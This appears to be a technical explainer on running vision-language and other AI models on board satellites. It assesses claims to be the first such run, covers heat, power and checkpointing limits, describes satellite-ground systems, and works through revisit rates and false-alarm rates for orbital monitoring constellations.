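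Loft Orbital's *From One Satellite to Constellations* (2026), a company post of 30 June, also uses the phrase "first reported". The post adds little support, because Loft's website credits the claim to TechCrunch, and Fernholz had interviewed Loft. IEEE Spectrum's wording seems the safest. According to AInauten News' *NASA Puts Google’s Gemma Large Language Model in Orbit* (2026), which summarises the magazine's report, this was the first VLM in orbit to analyse images from a satellite's own sensor. That would still be true if someone had earlier uploaded stock pictures to a VLM in space, as Du and colleagues did with Prithvi.

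### Five conditions

The demonstration met five conditions at once:

- the satellite took the image itself;
- the model analysed the image on board;
- the request was an open-ended instruction in ordinary language;
- the answer was in words;
- nobody had trained the model for the task.

EO-1 and Φ-Sat-1 met the first two requirements. Several language models that reached orbit in 2025 met the others but had no images to analyse.

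### Language models that worked only with text

A language model on the International Space Station helped to keep a computer cool. Mousist (2025), in *ASTREA*, describes an experiment in September 2025 on IMAGIN-e, the same space-station computer that ran the compressed Prithvi model. A small control program adjusted the speed of 15 of the computer's 16 processor cores and switched them on or off. It had to keep them as busy as possible without letting the temperature pass 57 °C. The program had learned to do this by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. This type of controller chooses its actions to maximise the total of

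reward + α × entropy,

where entropy measures how varied its choices are. If it has two options and picks each half the time, the entropy is 0.69. If it picks one of them 90 percent of the time, the entropy is 0.33. A large α therefore encourages the controller to experiment, and a small one encourages it to stick with what has worked.

The language model was used only to recommend α. It was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.54 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, and it ran on the sixteenth core. Its prompt summarised how long the controller had recently gone without overheating, how quickly the temperature had changed and how much time it had spent near the limit. The model wrote a one-line reason and chose an option from a short menu, such as "increase exploration", which set α between 0.4 and 0.8.

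The language model took more than eight minutes to produce some answers. In the first trial in orbit, it reviewed the controller every 15 minutes, and the temperature passed the limit 82 times on average, compared with 66 without the model. The station spends about 45 minutes of each orbit in sunlight and 45 in shadow, so advice based on conditions in sunlight could arrive when the station was in shadow, or the reverse. Mousist then lengthened the interval to 90 minutes, a full orbit, and the average fell to 22.

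This is a large improvement, but the evidence for it is thin. Averages such as 22.33 suggest there were only three runs, and Mousist compared both trials with the same baseline figures. The amount of sunlight the station receives also changes from week to week, which could explain some of the difference.

Mousist claims to have run the first LLM-based "agentic" supervisor in real flight conditions, as far as the author knows. Qwen2.5 met the fifth condition because nobody had tuned it for thermal control, but it never processed an image. Mousist credits an earlier project, Space Llama, with running the first open-source language model on the station. Booz Allen and Meta built Space Llama to help astronauts find technical documentation and plan maintenance.

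Starcloud, a startup that wants to build data centres in space, used far more powerful hardware. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Starcloud's first satellite launched on 2 November 2025. It was about the size of a dorm-room refrigerator and carried an H100, a chip made for data centres. The following month it ran Google's Gemma and returned the model's responses to Earth. Starcloud describes this as the first run of "a version of Gemini" in space, though Gemini is a separate, closed family of Google models. Starcloud also says its satellite was the first spacecraft to train a language model, a small one called nanoGPT.

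With these runs, Starcloud had Gemma working in orbit about four months before YAM-9 did. But the runs demonstrated a language model producing text, while YAM-9's task was to interpret new pictures of the Earth. Google's *Inside the Gemmaverse* obscures this difference by listing NASA, Starcloud and Satlyt together as teams that run Gemma in orbit for image analysis, saving bandwidth and routing messages between satellites, although Satlyt's version, for one, cannot accept images.

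Chinese satellites ran a general-purpose language model a little before Starcloud did. GuoXing Aerospace Technology, a company in Chengdu also known as Adaspace, uploaded Alibaba's Qwen3 to a constellation of 12 satellites. ARY News' *Alibaba’s Qwen-3 becomes first AI model to operate in orbit* dates the runs to November 2025 and reports that the answer to a question sent from the ground came back in under two minutes. EO-1's classifiers ran two decades earlier, so the headline is wrong if they count as AI models. The company's own claim, quoted in China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026), is narrower and covers only the upload of a "general-purpose large-scale AI model" to a working constellation.

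### Chinese models for satellite images

The same constellation also carried an image-analysis model with 8 billion weights. *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*, an article that the Hangzhou government published in February 2026, reports that this model surveyed 189 square kilometres of northwest China in November 2025. It identified stadiums and bridges despite heavy snow.

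This is a second counterexample to Fernholz's opening sentence, and it is much closer in time to YAM-9 than EO-1 was. It is weaker evidence against JPL's claim, because an ordinary object detector trained on labelled examples can find stadiums and bridges, and the article describes a "remote sensing model" without mentioning written questions or answers.

JigonGPT is a more serious rival. The Institute of Computing Technology's *The Intelligent Machine Center has developed a space-based large-scale model* (2025) describes how researchers combined a language model called Aquila with an image encoder, which makes JigonGPT a VLM by the usual definition. The team used quantization and distillation to reduce the first version from 1.02 billion weights to 0.23 billion. The smallest Gemma 3 that accepts images has about 17 times as many weights as the reduced version.

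The team reports that compression reduced the model's performance in interpreting satellite images by 5.2 percent, and that the compressed model scored 39.91 percent on BLEU-4. This measure compares runs of up to four words in the model's text with a reference text, so a description that puts a harbour on the wrong side of a city could still score well if its wording is similar.

The researchers sent JigonGPT to an Earth-observation satellite, Dongfang Huiyan Gaofen 01, in 12 uploads because the radio link kept dropping out. The institute's May 2025 announcement gives the model's time in orbit as more than 100 days in one place and more than 140 in another, so the model must have been there by the end of January 2025, and perhaps by late December 2024. Either date is well over a year before YAM-9's run. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPOST, called the deployment a world first for a large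 AI model.

The institute lists image analysis and conversation among JigonGPT's functions, and the team used it to create a "digital person" that posts on Chinese social media. But the announcement doesn't describe any picture the model analysed in orbit, or any question and answer about one. If the team did ask the model about a new picture before 16 April 2026, JPL's claim in the abstract is wrong. The "zero-shot" claim in the title might still be true, because JigonGPT's makers built it for satellite images, while Gemma 3 is a general-purpose model that JPL did not train further.

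The company behind the 12-satellite constellation says it launched China's first satellite for large AI models even earlier, in September 2024. The statement appears in a draft share-listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's document site. A large model can be text-only, so the date alone doesn't contradict JPL's claim.

The table compares these systems on the conditions that separate them. All of them had a model on board.

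| System | Date in orbit | New image from its own camera | Open-ended written request | Answer in words | No training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | from 2003 | yes | no | no | no |
| Φ-Sat-1 | 2020 | yes | no | no | no |
| JigonGPT | by January 2025 | not reported | designed for it | designed for it | no, built for satellite images |
| Prithvi on IMAGIN-e | 2025 | no, uploaded | no | no | no |
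| ASTREA | September 2025 | no | no, fixed form | partly | yes |
| Qwen3 | November 2025 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 8-billion-weight image model | November 2025 | unclear | unclear | unclear | no, built for satellite images |
| Gemma on Starcloud-1 | December 2025 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma 3 on YAM-9 | April 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only YAM-9 has a reported run that meets every condition, so the claim holds on the public evidence. One well-documented test of JigonGPT could still disprove its broader version.

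### Claims after YAM-9

*Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language Model*, a paper for the August 2026 SmallSat conference in Salt Lake City, also claims "one of the first demonstrations" of a compact VLM on the image-processing computer of a high-resolution satellite. The team ran Gemma-3n, a model with about 3.8 billion weights, on hardware based on Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The model answered in under two seconds, and the computer used about 15 watts.

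The abstract says that the test images came from orbit, but not that the computer was in orbit when it processed them. A team can download satellite images and run the same test in a laboratory. The result is good evidence that such a model fits within a satellite's power budget, but not that it has worked in space. In October, Huang and colleagues claimed the first academic work to "deploy and sustain" VLM inference in orbit. YAM-9 had run its VLM six months earlier, so their claim depends on the words "academic" and "sustain".

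### A narrow problem and a general model

The first demonstration of a capability can still be a small advance. Brown (2026) argues in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* that almost none of the AI now in space resembles human judgment. Engineers use it when a signal would take too long, the downlink is too small, or there are too many spacecraft for people to watch.

Brown's best example is AEGIS, software that has chosen laser targets for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars since 2016. It compares the brightness, texture and shape of rocks in the rover's pictures with criteria that geologists wrote in advance. Over its first four years, it hit the kind of material they wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent when the rover team had to aim without seeing the terrain. AEGIS has the advantage because it can use pictures that the team won't see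 until a day later, not because it has more geological knowledge.

Much of this applies to YAM-9. JPL's preprint presents NAVI-Orbital as a way to deal with limited downlink, the same reason ESA gave for filtering clouds on Φ-Sat-1. The demonstration also involved little independent action. Gemma 3 described two pictures, whereas AEGIS aims a laser and EO-1 changed its own observing schedule.

The difference is that one model can do many jobs. Φ-Sat-2 has a separate application for each task, while Gemma 3 used the same weights to sort the benchmark photographs into a list of scene types and to handle both of JPL's requests in orbit. Geologists also decide what AEGIS looks for, but they can only describe it using the visual features its programmers gave it. A prompt can refer to anything the model learned to recognise in training, including things nobody on the mission had thought of before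 launch.

That range has limits. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* found that results can depend materially on how the prompt is worded. A general model also uses more energy. At 15 watts for two seconds, the SmallSat team's model would need 30 joules per answer, about 50 times as much as Φ-Sat-1's cloud filter needed per image.

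## Late 2026: keeping a vision-language model running through heat, power cuts and restarts

Running a VLM produces heat, which a satellite has trouble getting rid of in orbit. On one satellite, a VLM warmed its computer's casing from 45 °C to 55 °C in 48 seconds, and the satellite cut the computer's power before the job finished. Huang and colleagues measured this while developing OrbitWeaver, a program that lets an interrupted model resume where it stopped. In October 2026 they reported a 72-hour test on two satellites, called Sat-1 and Sat-2. Sat-2 has a Jetson AGX Orin, as YAM-9 does, and Sat-1 has a smaller Orin NX.

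### Heat, batteries and faults

A satellite can lose heat only as radiation, which grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Warming a surface from 30 °C (303 kelvin) to 55 °C (328 kelvin) therefore increases it by a factor of only

(328 ÷ 303)⁴ = 1.37.

If the computer's heat output doubles, the satellite has to get a lot hotter before it can radiate all of it away.

In *Deciphering the Enigma of Satellite Computing with COTS Devices*, Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe running ordinary commercial computers for over 1,000 hours on BUPT-1, a 17-kilogram satellite. A ten-hour job at only about 9 watts pushed the temperature past 30 °C, the upper limit for the satellite's interior. Moving between sunlight and shadow usually changed the temperature by less than 5 °C.

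The battery also limits how long the computer can run. BUPT-1 can store 230 watt-hours, but Xing and colleagues recommend using no more than 30 percent of that, or 69 watt-hours, before recharging. Deeper discharge wears batteries out faster, and raising the average depth of discharge from 25 to 30 percent shortens their life by about a quarter. Without sunlight, a Jetson AGX Orin running at 60 watts would use 69 watt-hours in 69 minutes, even if nothing else on the satellite needed power.

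A satellite's computer can also lose power or restart for reasons unrelated to its own work, such as when a radio transmitter needs the electricity or when radiation flips a bit in memory and triggers an automatic restart. In the worst cases Huang and colleagues found, restarts came once a minute. Interruptions were on average 36 and 42 seconds apart in two recordings from Sat-1, and 108 and 122 seconds apart in two from Sat-2.

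A request with eight images takes about three minutes. If interruptions came at random, the chance of getting three minutes without one would be

e^(−180 ÷ 122) = 0.23

in the better Sat-2 recording and e^(−180 ÷ 36) = 0.007 in the worse Sat-1 recording. A program that had to start again after every interruption would need about four attempts in the first case and about 150 in the second. Overheating isn't random, though. If the computer always reaches its temperature limit before the job is done, no number of attempts will be enough.

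### What a power cut erases

The KV cache, where each layer of a VLM stores a key and a value for every token, can take up more memory than the model itself. Qwen3-VL 2B, the model that ran on both satellites, has 28 layers, and each key or value has 1,024 numbers of two bytes. One token therefore adds

2 × 28 × 1,024 × 2 = 114,688 bytes,

and a request with 32,768 tokens builds a cache of 3.8 gigabytes. The model's weights, at four bits each, take up only about one gigabyte.

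The solid-state drive holds a permanent copy of the weights, but the KV cache exists only in main memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. After a restart, the computer still has the model, the images and the prompt, but the model has to process the images and prompt again to rebuild the cache.

OrbitWeaver prevents this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of unfinished work, to the drive. Saving more frequently reduces the work that must be repeated after a shutdown, but it takes more time and wears out the drive faster. The best frequency is different for each stage of inference.

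While encoding an image, OrbitWeaver saves the whole set of patches after each layer, because the encoder can't finish one part of the image before the rest. OrbitWeaver needs only the latest set, so each save overwrites the older of two copies on the drive. If the power fails during a save, the newer copy is still intact.

**Reading the input.** Here the language model can work through the tokens in chunks, and two kinds of data need saving. Keys and values remain useful until the answer is complete. A layer's output, known as its hidden state, is useful only until the next layer has processed it. Saving both after every layer would take 15.4 gigabytes for one long request. Saving only after a chunk has passed through all the layers takes much less space, but a shutdown can then wipe out nearly a whole chunk of work. The team's figures correspond to chunks of 512 tokens, so the loss could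 be as large as

512 × 28 = 14,336 token-layers,

where one token-layer is the work of passing one token through one layer. OrbitWeaver divides the work into blocks of 512 tokens and four layers. It saves the keys and values from each block, but the hidden states only at the end of the block. This takes 9.6 gigabytes and limits the loss to 2,048 token-layers.

While the model writes its answer, each new token adds little to the cache, but saving after every token would more than double the time this stage takes. Saving only the words written so far would take almost no time, but rebuilding the cache from them would take over 50 seconds. OrbitWeaver therefore saves the new keys and values every few tokens. After a shutdown, recalculating the few unsaved tokens takes little time compared with reloading the weights, which it has to do anyway.

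Each checkpoint ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the saved data. After a restart, OrbitWeaver ignores any checkpoint whose checksum is missing or wrong.

### One interrupted request

Huang and colleagues describe a request on Sat-1 that took three periods of computing, separated by two shutdowns. The block numbers below are invented, but the sequence matches the one they describe. The request's 32,768 tokens are split into 64 chunks and the model's 28 layers into seven groups of four, so the model has 64 × 7 = 448 blocks to process.

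1. The encoder finishes the images, and the language model completes 180 blocks. It is partway through block 181 when the casing reaches 55 °C and the satellite cuts the power.
2. The computer cools and restarts. OrbitWeaver finds the last valid checkpoint, reloads the weights and the saved data, and resumes at block 181. The satellite cuts the power again during block 411.
3. After another restart, the model redoes block 411, finishes the other 37 and writes its 64-token answer.

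The two shutdowns made the model repeat at most two blocks of work, less than half a percent of the total, and added the time it took to restart. Without checkpoints, the model would have started again from the first image in both the second and third periods. The team ran a separate request without checkpoints on Sat-1, and the model was still processing its input after the third period.

Restarting can use up most of a short period: if reloading everything takes 25 seconds, a 36-second period leaves 11 seconds for new work. OrbitWeaver therefore starts calculating before it has finished loading, so the loading order matters. Suppose one group of layers takes two seconds to load and provides six seconds of work, while another takes five seconds to load and provides one second of work. If the first group loads first, the processor waits only two seconds, because the second group loads while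 it works. If the second group loads first, the processor waits five seconds, works for one, then waits one more second for the first group, a total of six seconds of waiting. OrbitWeaver calculates the best order for all the layers in under a tenth of a second.

### How much OrbitWeaver helped

The team ran the speed comparisons on the ground, using the same types of computer as on the satellites and replaying recorded interruptions from Sat-1, Sat-2 and a NASA satellite called Dellingr. They compared OrbitWeaver with two versions of SONIC, a system for small devices with unreliable power, and with HCache, which restores a language model's working memory in data centres.

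| Method | What it saves | OrbitWeaver's largest speedup | OrbitWeaver's average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC, by layer | keys, values and every hidden state | 4.07 times | 2.95 times |
| SONIC, by chunk | keys and values of finished chunks | 2.89 times | 1.98 times |
| HCache | hidden states, to recalculate keys and values | 2.67 times | 1.65 times |

The abstract's figure of 4.07 times is the best result against the slowest method. The average gain over HCache, 1.65 times, is a fairer guide to what OrbitWeaver adds. These figures exclude requests that the other methods never finished. In the recording with the shortest periods, only OrbitWeaver could complete requests for two of the larger models. But the team had to reimplement SONIC, which doesn't support GPUs, and HCache, whose code isn't public. Better-tuned versions might narrow the gap.

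When nothing interrupted the model, checkpoints added less than 5 percent to both running time and energy use.

In orbit, each satellite processed 25 requests of about 32,000 tokens. The satellites cut the power 91 times, interrupting 41 of the 50 requests, but all 50 finished within the 20-minute limit. This is strong evidence that recovery works in real conditions, but weaker evidence about continuous operation, because 25 requests of at most 20 minutes fill no more than 8 hours and 20 minutes of each satellite's 72 hours. Huang and colleagues also don't report how many of the answers were correct.

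Giving the model less to process would also reduce interruptions. With the tile filter that Janveja and colleagues tested on the ground, a question that took five to seven minutes to answer would take about 90 to 130 seconds, close to the average time between interruptions on Sat-2. An operator could use such a filter together with OrbitWeaver.

### A wildfire detector with 150,000 weights

For some tasks, a satellite doesn't need a VLM. In October 2026, a team led by Thales Alenia Space presented a wildfire detector with about 150,000 weights, roughly 13,000 times fewer than Qwen3-VL 2B. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues, 2026) reports that it marked burning pixels with an F1 score of 94.65 percent on 1,174 test tiles. On an AMD Versal board, the detector processed six tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 0.11 seconds. The board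 drew about 30 watts on average and around 40 at peak.

At that speed, the detector would process the 6,700 by 6,700 pixel picture in less than a second, around 400 times faster than LLaVA-1.5, which took five to seven minutes. The comparison is rough because the two models do different jobs on different hardware.

The detector also uses infrared data, which a VLM like Gemma 3 never receives. It takes two infrared bands and one blue band, because active fires are bright in shortwave infrared. In a smaller preliminary test, a version limited to visible colours found 20 percent of the burning pixels, while the version with infrared found 91 percent. A VLM might notice smoke in an ordinary colour picture, but changing the prompt can't give it the missing infrared data.

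Small models still need careful engineering. The team stored the weights and pixel values with eight bits each. The F1 score fell by less than half a point when they scaled the pixels by dividing by a constant, but it fell from 92 percent to 0.2 percent when they instead centred each band around its average.

The software around the detector was far slower than the detector, so a model's own speed is a poor estimate of how soon an answer will be ready. When the team ran the full process under a program that schedules several onboard applications, the same six tiles took 190 seconds. Running ten jobs at once cut this to 56 seconds per job. Foulon and colleagues attribute most of the delay to unoptimised code for cutting and reassembling images, to starting each step in its own isolated environment, and to a test bench where the accelerator was on a separate board. They ran all these tests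 on the ground, and a flight version could be much faster.

### A detector with a language model attached

*SAT-Edge-Agent* (He and Xu, August 2026) reports a similar imbalance. In the system it describes, a detector finds objects and a language model explains the results to an operator. In 20 runs on one picture, a complete request took 29.4 seconds on average, of which the detector took 0.86 seconds. The first words of the answer appeared after 16 seconds.

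The detector found seven aircraft in this picture and gave each one a type, a confidence score, an outline and a location. The locations came from information supplied with the dataset, so this result doesn't show that the system can work out where an object is. The system sends these structured results before the language model writes its summary, so another program could use them straight away. An operator who needs only positions and types could switch off the summary.

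The power figures are rough. In a separate trial, a plug-in meter measured 8 to 9 watts while the system was working and about 3 watts when it was idle. He and Xu ran the system only on the ground and don't report the detector's accuracy, so the results show that the parts work together but not how many aircraft the detector would miss.

*VISO* (2025) describes another design, a detector that takes the name of an object and locates matching objects in a satellite picture. The team trained it on 3.4 million pairs of image regions and descriptions. On benchmarks, it beat general VLMs at zero-shot detection by 34.1 percent in average precision, using one twenty-seventh of the computation. It may be a better choice for an operator who wants to find a new kind of object but doesn't need a description of the scene.

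### Sharing the work with the ground

Operators can also run a small VLM on the satellite and send difficult questions to a larger one on the ground. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested two sizes of Qwen2-VL on questions about aerial and satellite pictures. The version with 2 billion weights got 55.9 percent right and the one with 7 billion got 68 percent, but only the smaller one fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory on their Jetson Orin NX.

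Their system, Grace, decides which questions to pass on partly by how confident the small model is. It multiplies the probabilities of the n tokens in the answer and takes the nth root. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71.

This is below the threshold of 0.75, so the satellite queues the image to be sent to the ground. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 would stay on the satellite, and nobody would check it.

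Grace answered 83.25 percent of questions correctly on low-resolution pictures and 78.8 percent on high-resolution ones. The larger model alone scored 68 percent, so sharing the work can't be the only reason for the improvement. Grace also gives both models similar pictures with answers written by experts, and these examples probably account for much of the gain.

The average answer took 6.3 seconds for low-resolution pictures and 7.9 seconds for high-resolution ones, but Li and colleagues emulated the satellite on the ground and shortened its orbit to save time. They describe real contacts as lasting about five minutes, with 90 minutes between them. A question that arises at a random moment would then wait an average of

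(90 ÷ 95) × 45 = 43 minutes

for the next contact. If the satellite passed on just one question in ten, this would add more than four minutes to the average answer.

SpaceVerse, a related system from some of the same researchers, saves time by spotting difficult images before the small model starts to answer. It also sends down only the relevant parts of each image. *A Satellite-Ground Synergistic Large Vision-Language Model System for Earth Observation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that cutting the transmitted data to a fifth this way lowered performance on one object-detection test by 4.1 percent, while removing parts at random lowered it by 72.7 percent. These tests were also emulations on the ground.

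A third approach splits a single model, so that the satellite runs the first layers and the ground runs the rest. *In-Orbit Computing for Remote Sensing* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on a set of land-cover tasks. Splitting the model took 6.7 seconds, compared with 8.8 on the fastest onboard computer and 11.4 when everything was sent to the ground. Splitting the model this way only works while a ground station is in view. Satellites could also divide a model among themselves, but *Communication-Efficient Collaborative LLM Inference over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) found in simulations that models run faster on one satellite unless they have billions of weights.

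### When a general model is worth its cost

A small detector works better than a VLM when operators know the target in advance and want to check every image. A satellite that takes 10,000 images a day would need 61 hours to process them all with a VLM, at the 22 seconds per image that Qwen3-VL took in orbit. The wildfire detector would need about 46 minutes if each image had 16 million pixels, not counting the surrounding software. The detector also maps the fire precisely, while a VLM's description might omit which side of the valley is burning.

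A general VLM is more useful when the target is new and there are few images to check. After an earthquake, for example, an operator might want to know which railway stations look damaged in 40 new images. There may not be enough pictures of damaged stations to train a detector, but a VLM could describe all 40 images in about 15 minutes of computing, spread over five sessions.

Even then, sending the images down may be easier. Over the 100-megabit link in the first section's example, 40 images would take about five minutes, which is shorter than one pass over a ground station. The VLM is worth running if the link is much slower, if other data already fill it, or if the satellite has to choose its next picture before it can contact the ground.

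Operators can also use the two together. If a detector flagged 2 percent of the day's 10,000 images, a VLM could describe those 200 in about 75 minutes. But the VLM would never receive images of anything the detector hadn't learned to flag, so this arrangement loses much of the flexibility that makes a general model attractive.

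## From single images to continuous monitoring: plans, errors and surveillance

Loft Orbital wants to turn prompts like those YAM-9 answered into standing requests. The company's Sarah Preston told ScienceAlert that the goal is for satellites to work like a "continuous lookout". A customer would ask them to watch a coastline for oil spills or flag new construction near a border, and the satellites would report only when a scene matched the request.

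The border request is difficult because one picture can't show that a building is new, though it may show an oil slick. The satellite would need an earlier picture of the same place, or a list of the buildings already there, and a model that could reliably compare the new picture with either one. The tasks JPL has reported for Gemma 3 on YAM-9 all involved single scenes.

### From 12 satellites to 50

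Loft operated 12 satellites in June 2026 and would need 50 to 100 for global coverage, according to Barrientos in *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time*. ScienceAlert reports that the researchers estimate real-time coverage of the whole planet would take around 100. The count of 12 fits Loft Orbital's *Loft and EarthDaily Analytics Mark Record Launch with Six Satellites* (2026), which announced in April that a launch of six satellites would double the fleet.

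Loft Orbital said in a post on 30 June that it had launched 14 satellites since 2021, and it expects that number to double in 2027. Seven of the 14 were launched for another company, EarthDaily, whose constellation measures changes across the planet every day. Loft presumably can't use those seven to monitor a coast for another customer.

A constellation called Altair is closer to what Preston described. Orbitworks, a joint venture between Loft and the Emirati investor Marlan Space, builds the satellites in Abu Dhabi. The partners first planned ten, but on 9 September 2026 they announced a $1 billion expansion to 50, according to Satellite Today's *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation* (2026). Some will carry cameras and others radar, which works at night and through cloud. The technology site tbreak reports that the French company Mistral plans to run its AI models on board,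 and that the partners have not announced a detailed launch schedule for all 50.

Altair-1 launched on 2 October, according to The National's *First UAE-built commercial satellite completes historic launch in major step forward* (2026). Nine more satellites should follow over the next year, and the French space agency, CNES, has already bought some of the constellation's capacity, according to Semafor's August report, *UAE’s space industry expands with more private satellites* (2026).

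The partners make ambitious claims for the larger constellation. In the Orbitworks press release *World's Largest AI Infrastructure in Space announced by the president*, Hoban (2026) promises users an alert "within seconds". Hoban calls 50 satellites the threshold for a permanent capability, because one would always be close to an event. Whether that is true depends on how close a satellite has to be.

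### How often a satellite would pass

The first Altair satellite was bound for an orbit 500 kilometres up, according to The National's *UAE launches first homegrown satellite* (2026). Suppose that satellites at this height can tilt up to 45 degrees to either side. By the formula used earlier for CogniSAT-6, each can then photograph places up to 522 kilometres from the point directly beneath it, which gives it a corridor 1,044 kilometres wide. The point beneath the satellite travels about 613,000 kilometres a day, so the corridor sweeps over

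1,044 × 613,000 = 640 million square kilometres.

The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so an average place comes within range of one satellite about 1.25 times a day. With 50 satellites, one passes every 23 minutes, and with 100, every 11 or 12 minutes. About half of these passes happen at night, when an ordinary camera is of little use.

This is frequent but not continuous. At any moment, one satellite has a circle of about 855,000 square kilometres within range, or 0.17 percent of the Earth's surface. A hundred satellites would have at most 17 percent within range. Keeping every place in range all the time would take at least 600, and more in practice, because the circles would have to overlap.

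Published figures for other constellations are mostly similar. The imaging company Vantor plans to enlarge its fleet of ten satellites fivefold and add two dozen with lower resolution, according to Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026). Vantor expects to photograph any place on Earth every 15 minutes once the fleet is complete, after 2029. If the two dozen are in addition to the fivefold increase, Vantor will have about 74 satellites, and the calculation above gives an interval of 15 to 16 minutes for a fleet of that size.

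SSTL's *Rapid Revisit Constellations* describes a design with 48 satellites that would view one area an average of 80 times a day. The design does this with orbits tilted only about 28 degrees to the equator, which concentrate the passes over the tropics and never bring the satellites within range of Europe.

Satellogic's constellation is less encouraging, because its more than 50 satellites revisit a place at most eight times a day, according to eoPortal. One reason is that its cameras look no more than 25 degrees to the side, which narrows the corridor to about 470 kilometres. Even so, the geometry would allow about 14 daylight passes a day. A different eoPortal entry lists 20 scenes a day of a chosen place for a constellation of only 26 satellites, whose images are the same width. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so advertised revisit rates call for some caution.

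A fleet with a high revisit rate may also photograph only a small share of the world's land each day. According to Spatial Source's *Vantor plans new 20cm, 40cm satellite fleets*, Vantor's current WorldView Legion satellites can return to one place up to 15 times a day, but together they photograph about 3.5 million square kilometres a day, which is 2.3 percent of the world's land.

With the hypothetical camera from earlier sections, whose images are 20 kilometres across, 100 satellites would need about 10 hours to photograph the whole Earth once, even without pauses or clouds. In daylight only, they would need about 20 hours, or more than three days if their images were 5 kilometres across, like Satellogic's. The onboard model would also process images too slowly to keep up, because a satellite crosses 20 kilometres of ground in 2.8 seconds, while Qwen3-VL took 22 seconds per image in orbit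 and could run for only a few minutes at a time.

A group of 50 to 100 satellites could plausibly check a list of ports or dams several times an hour in daylight, but it could not watch the whole planet in real time. With a constant radio link through other satellites, the promised alert may arrive within seconds of the picture being taken. But the picture may be taken 20 minutes after the event, or the next morning if only cameras are available.

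### Most alerts about rare targets are wrong

Planet has tried onboard detection with a conventional object detector. On 25 March 2026, its satellite Pelican-4 photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and a model on the satellite's Jetson Orin found aeroplanes in the picture. Planet announced that the model did this "in moments", but later gave the time as "just a few minutes" on a company page. In the announcement, Planet reported a detection accuracy of 80 percent on uncorrected imagery and said engineers were working to improve the model's precision (the share of its detections that are right) and recall (the share of real targets it finds).

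A satellite that monitors continuously spends most of its time on scenes with nothing to find. This makes precision much harder to achieve than in a search for aeroplanes at an airport.

Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains the target, and the model catches 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other scenes. (These rates are invented, not measurements of Gemma 3.) A satellite that takes 10,000 images a day would collect 100,000 scenes in ten days. Of these, 100 contain the target, and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right is

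90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 0.018,

or less than 2 percent. Yet this model gives the right answer for 95 percent of all scenes, a better score than Gemma 3's 88 percent on the benchmark photographs. A model that never raised an alert would score 99.9 percent. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a lookout. To make half of the alerts right without catching fewer targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 1,100.

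A second model can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first model's. If it has the same error rates and examines every flagged scene, it confirms 81 of the 90 real targets and about 250 of the false alarms. Then 24 percent of the alerts are right, but the system misses nine more targets.

Asking the same model the same question again won't achieve this, because a cloud's shadow that looked like oil the first time probably still does. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 3 percent of the remaining alerts would be right. Radar and cameras tend to make different mistakes, which is a good argument for Altair's mixture of sensors, but the radar satellite has to arrive before the ship leaves.

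The other option is to send each image down with its alert so that a person can check it. At ten seconds per image, checking the roughly 509 alerts from one day would take about 85 minutes and would catch most of the false alarms. Sending the full images over the 100-megabit link in the first section's example would take 65 minutes, or just over eight passes. Nearly all of that time would be spent sending false alarms, so the false-alarm rate largely determines how much downlink the system saves.

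Cropping a 500-by-500-pixel square around each suspected target would reduce the total to about one minute, but the model would first have to locate the target correctly, which NAVI-Orbital isn't reported to do.

### Missed targets leave no trace

Checking the alerts doesn't find the ten targets that the first model missed. A satellite that reports only matches sends nothing whether it missed an oil spill or passed over clean water. It might also send nothing because cloud covered the coast or because it had cut the computer's power due to heat.

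With the older arrangement, the images reach an archive on the ground, where anyone who later hears about the spill can search them. The semantic compression that *NAVI-Orbital* proposes saves bandwidth but removes the evidence people would need to discover what the model missed.

Operators can keep some of this evidence without sending everything. The table shows how much data several options would require for one day of the hypothetical satellite's images, at 10,000 images of 96 megabytes each.

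| Sent to the ground each day | Data | Time on a 100-megabit link | What people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-byte log entry for every scene | 1 MB | 0.08 seconds | whether the model examined a place |
| A small, uncompressed thumbnail of every scene | 1.9 GB | 2.5 minutes | clouds, smoke and other large features |
| 1 percent of scenes, chosen at random | 9.6 GB | 13 minutes | common errors |
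| Every flagged scene | 49 GB | 65 minutes | false alarms |
| Every scene | 960 GB | 21 hours | anything visible to the camera |

The log is so small that there is little reason to leave it out. Each entry could contain the time, the position, codes for the prompt and model version, and the answer, even when it is "no". An operator could then tell an empty scene from one that the model never processed. He and Xu likewise treat their detector's structured output, rather than the written summary, as the authoritative result.

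The thumbnails in the table are 250 pixels across, so each pixel covers 80 metres. A person could see a large smoke plume that the model had missed, or cloud hiding the whole coast, but not a fishing boat.

Random samples are good at exposing common faults, such as a model that answers "no" to everything after a software error, but poor at finding rare misses. In the example above, the ten missed targets are scattered among about 95,000 scenes that the model didn't flag. People would have to examine about a quarter of those scenes to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one missed target.

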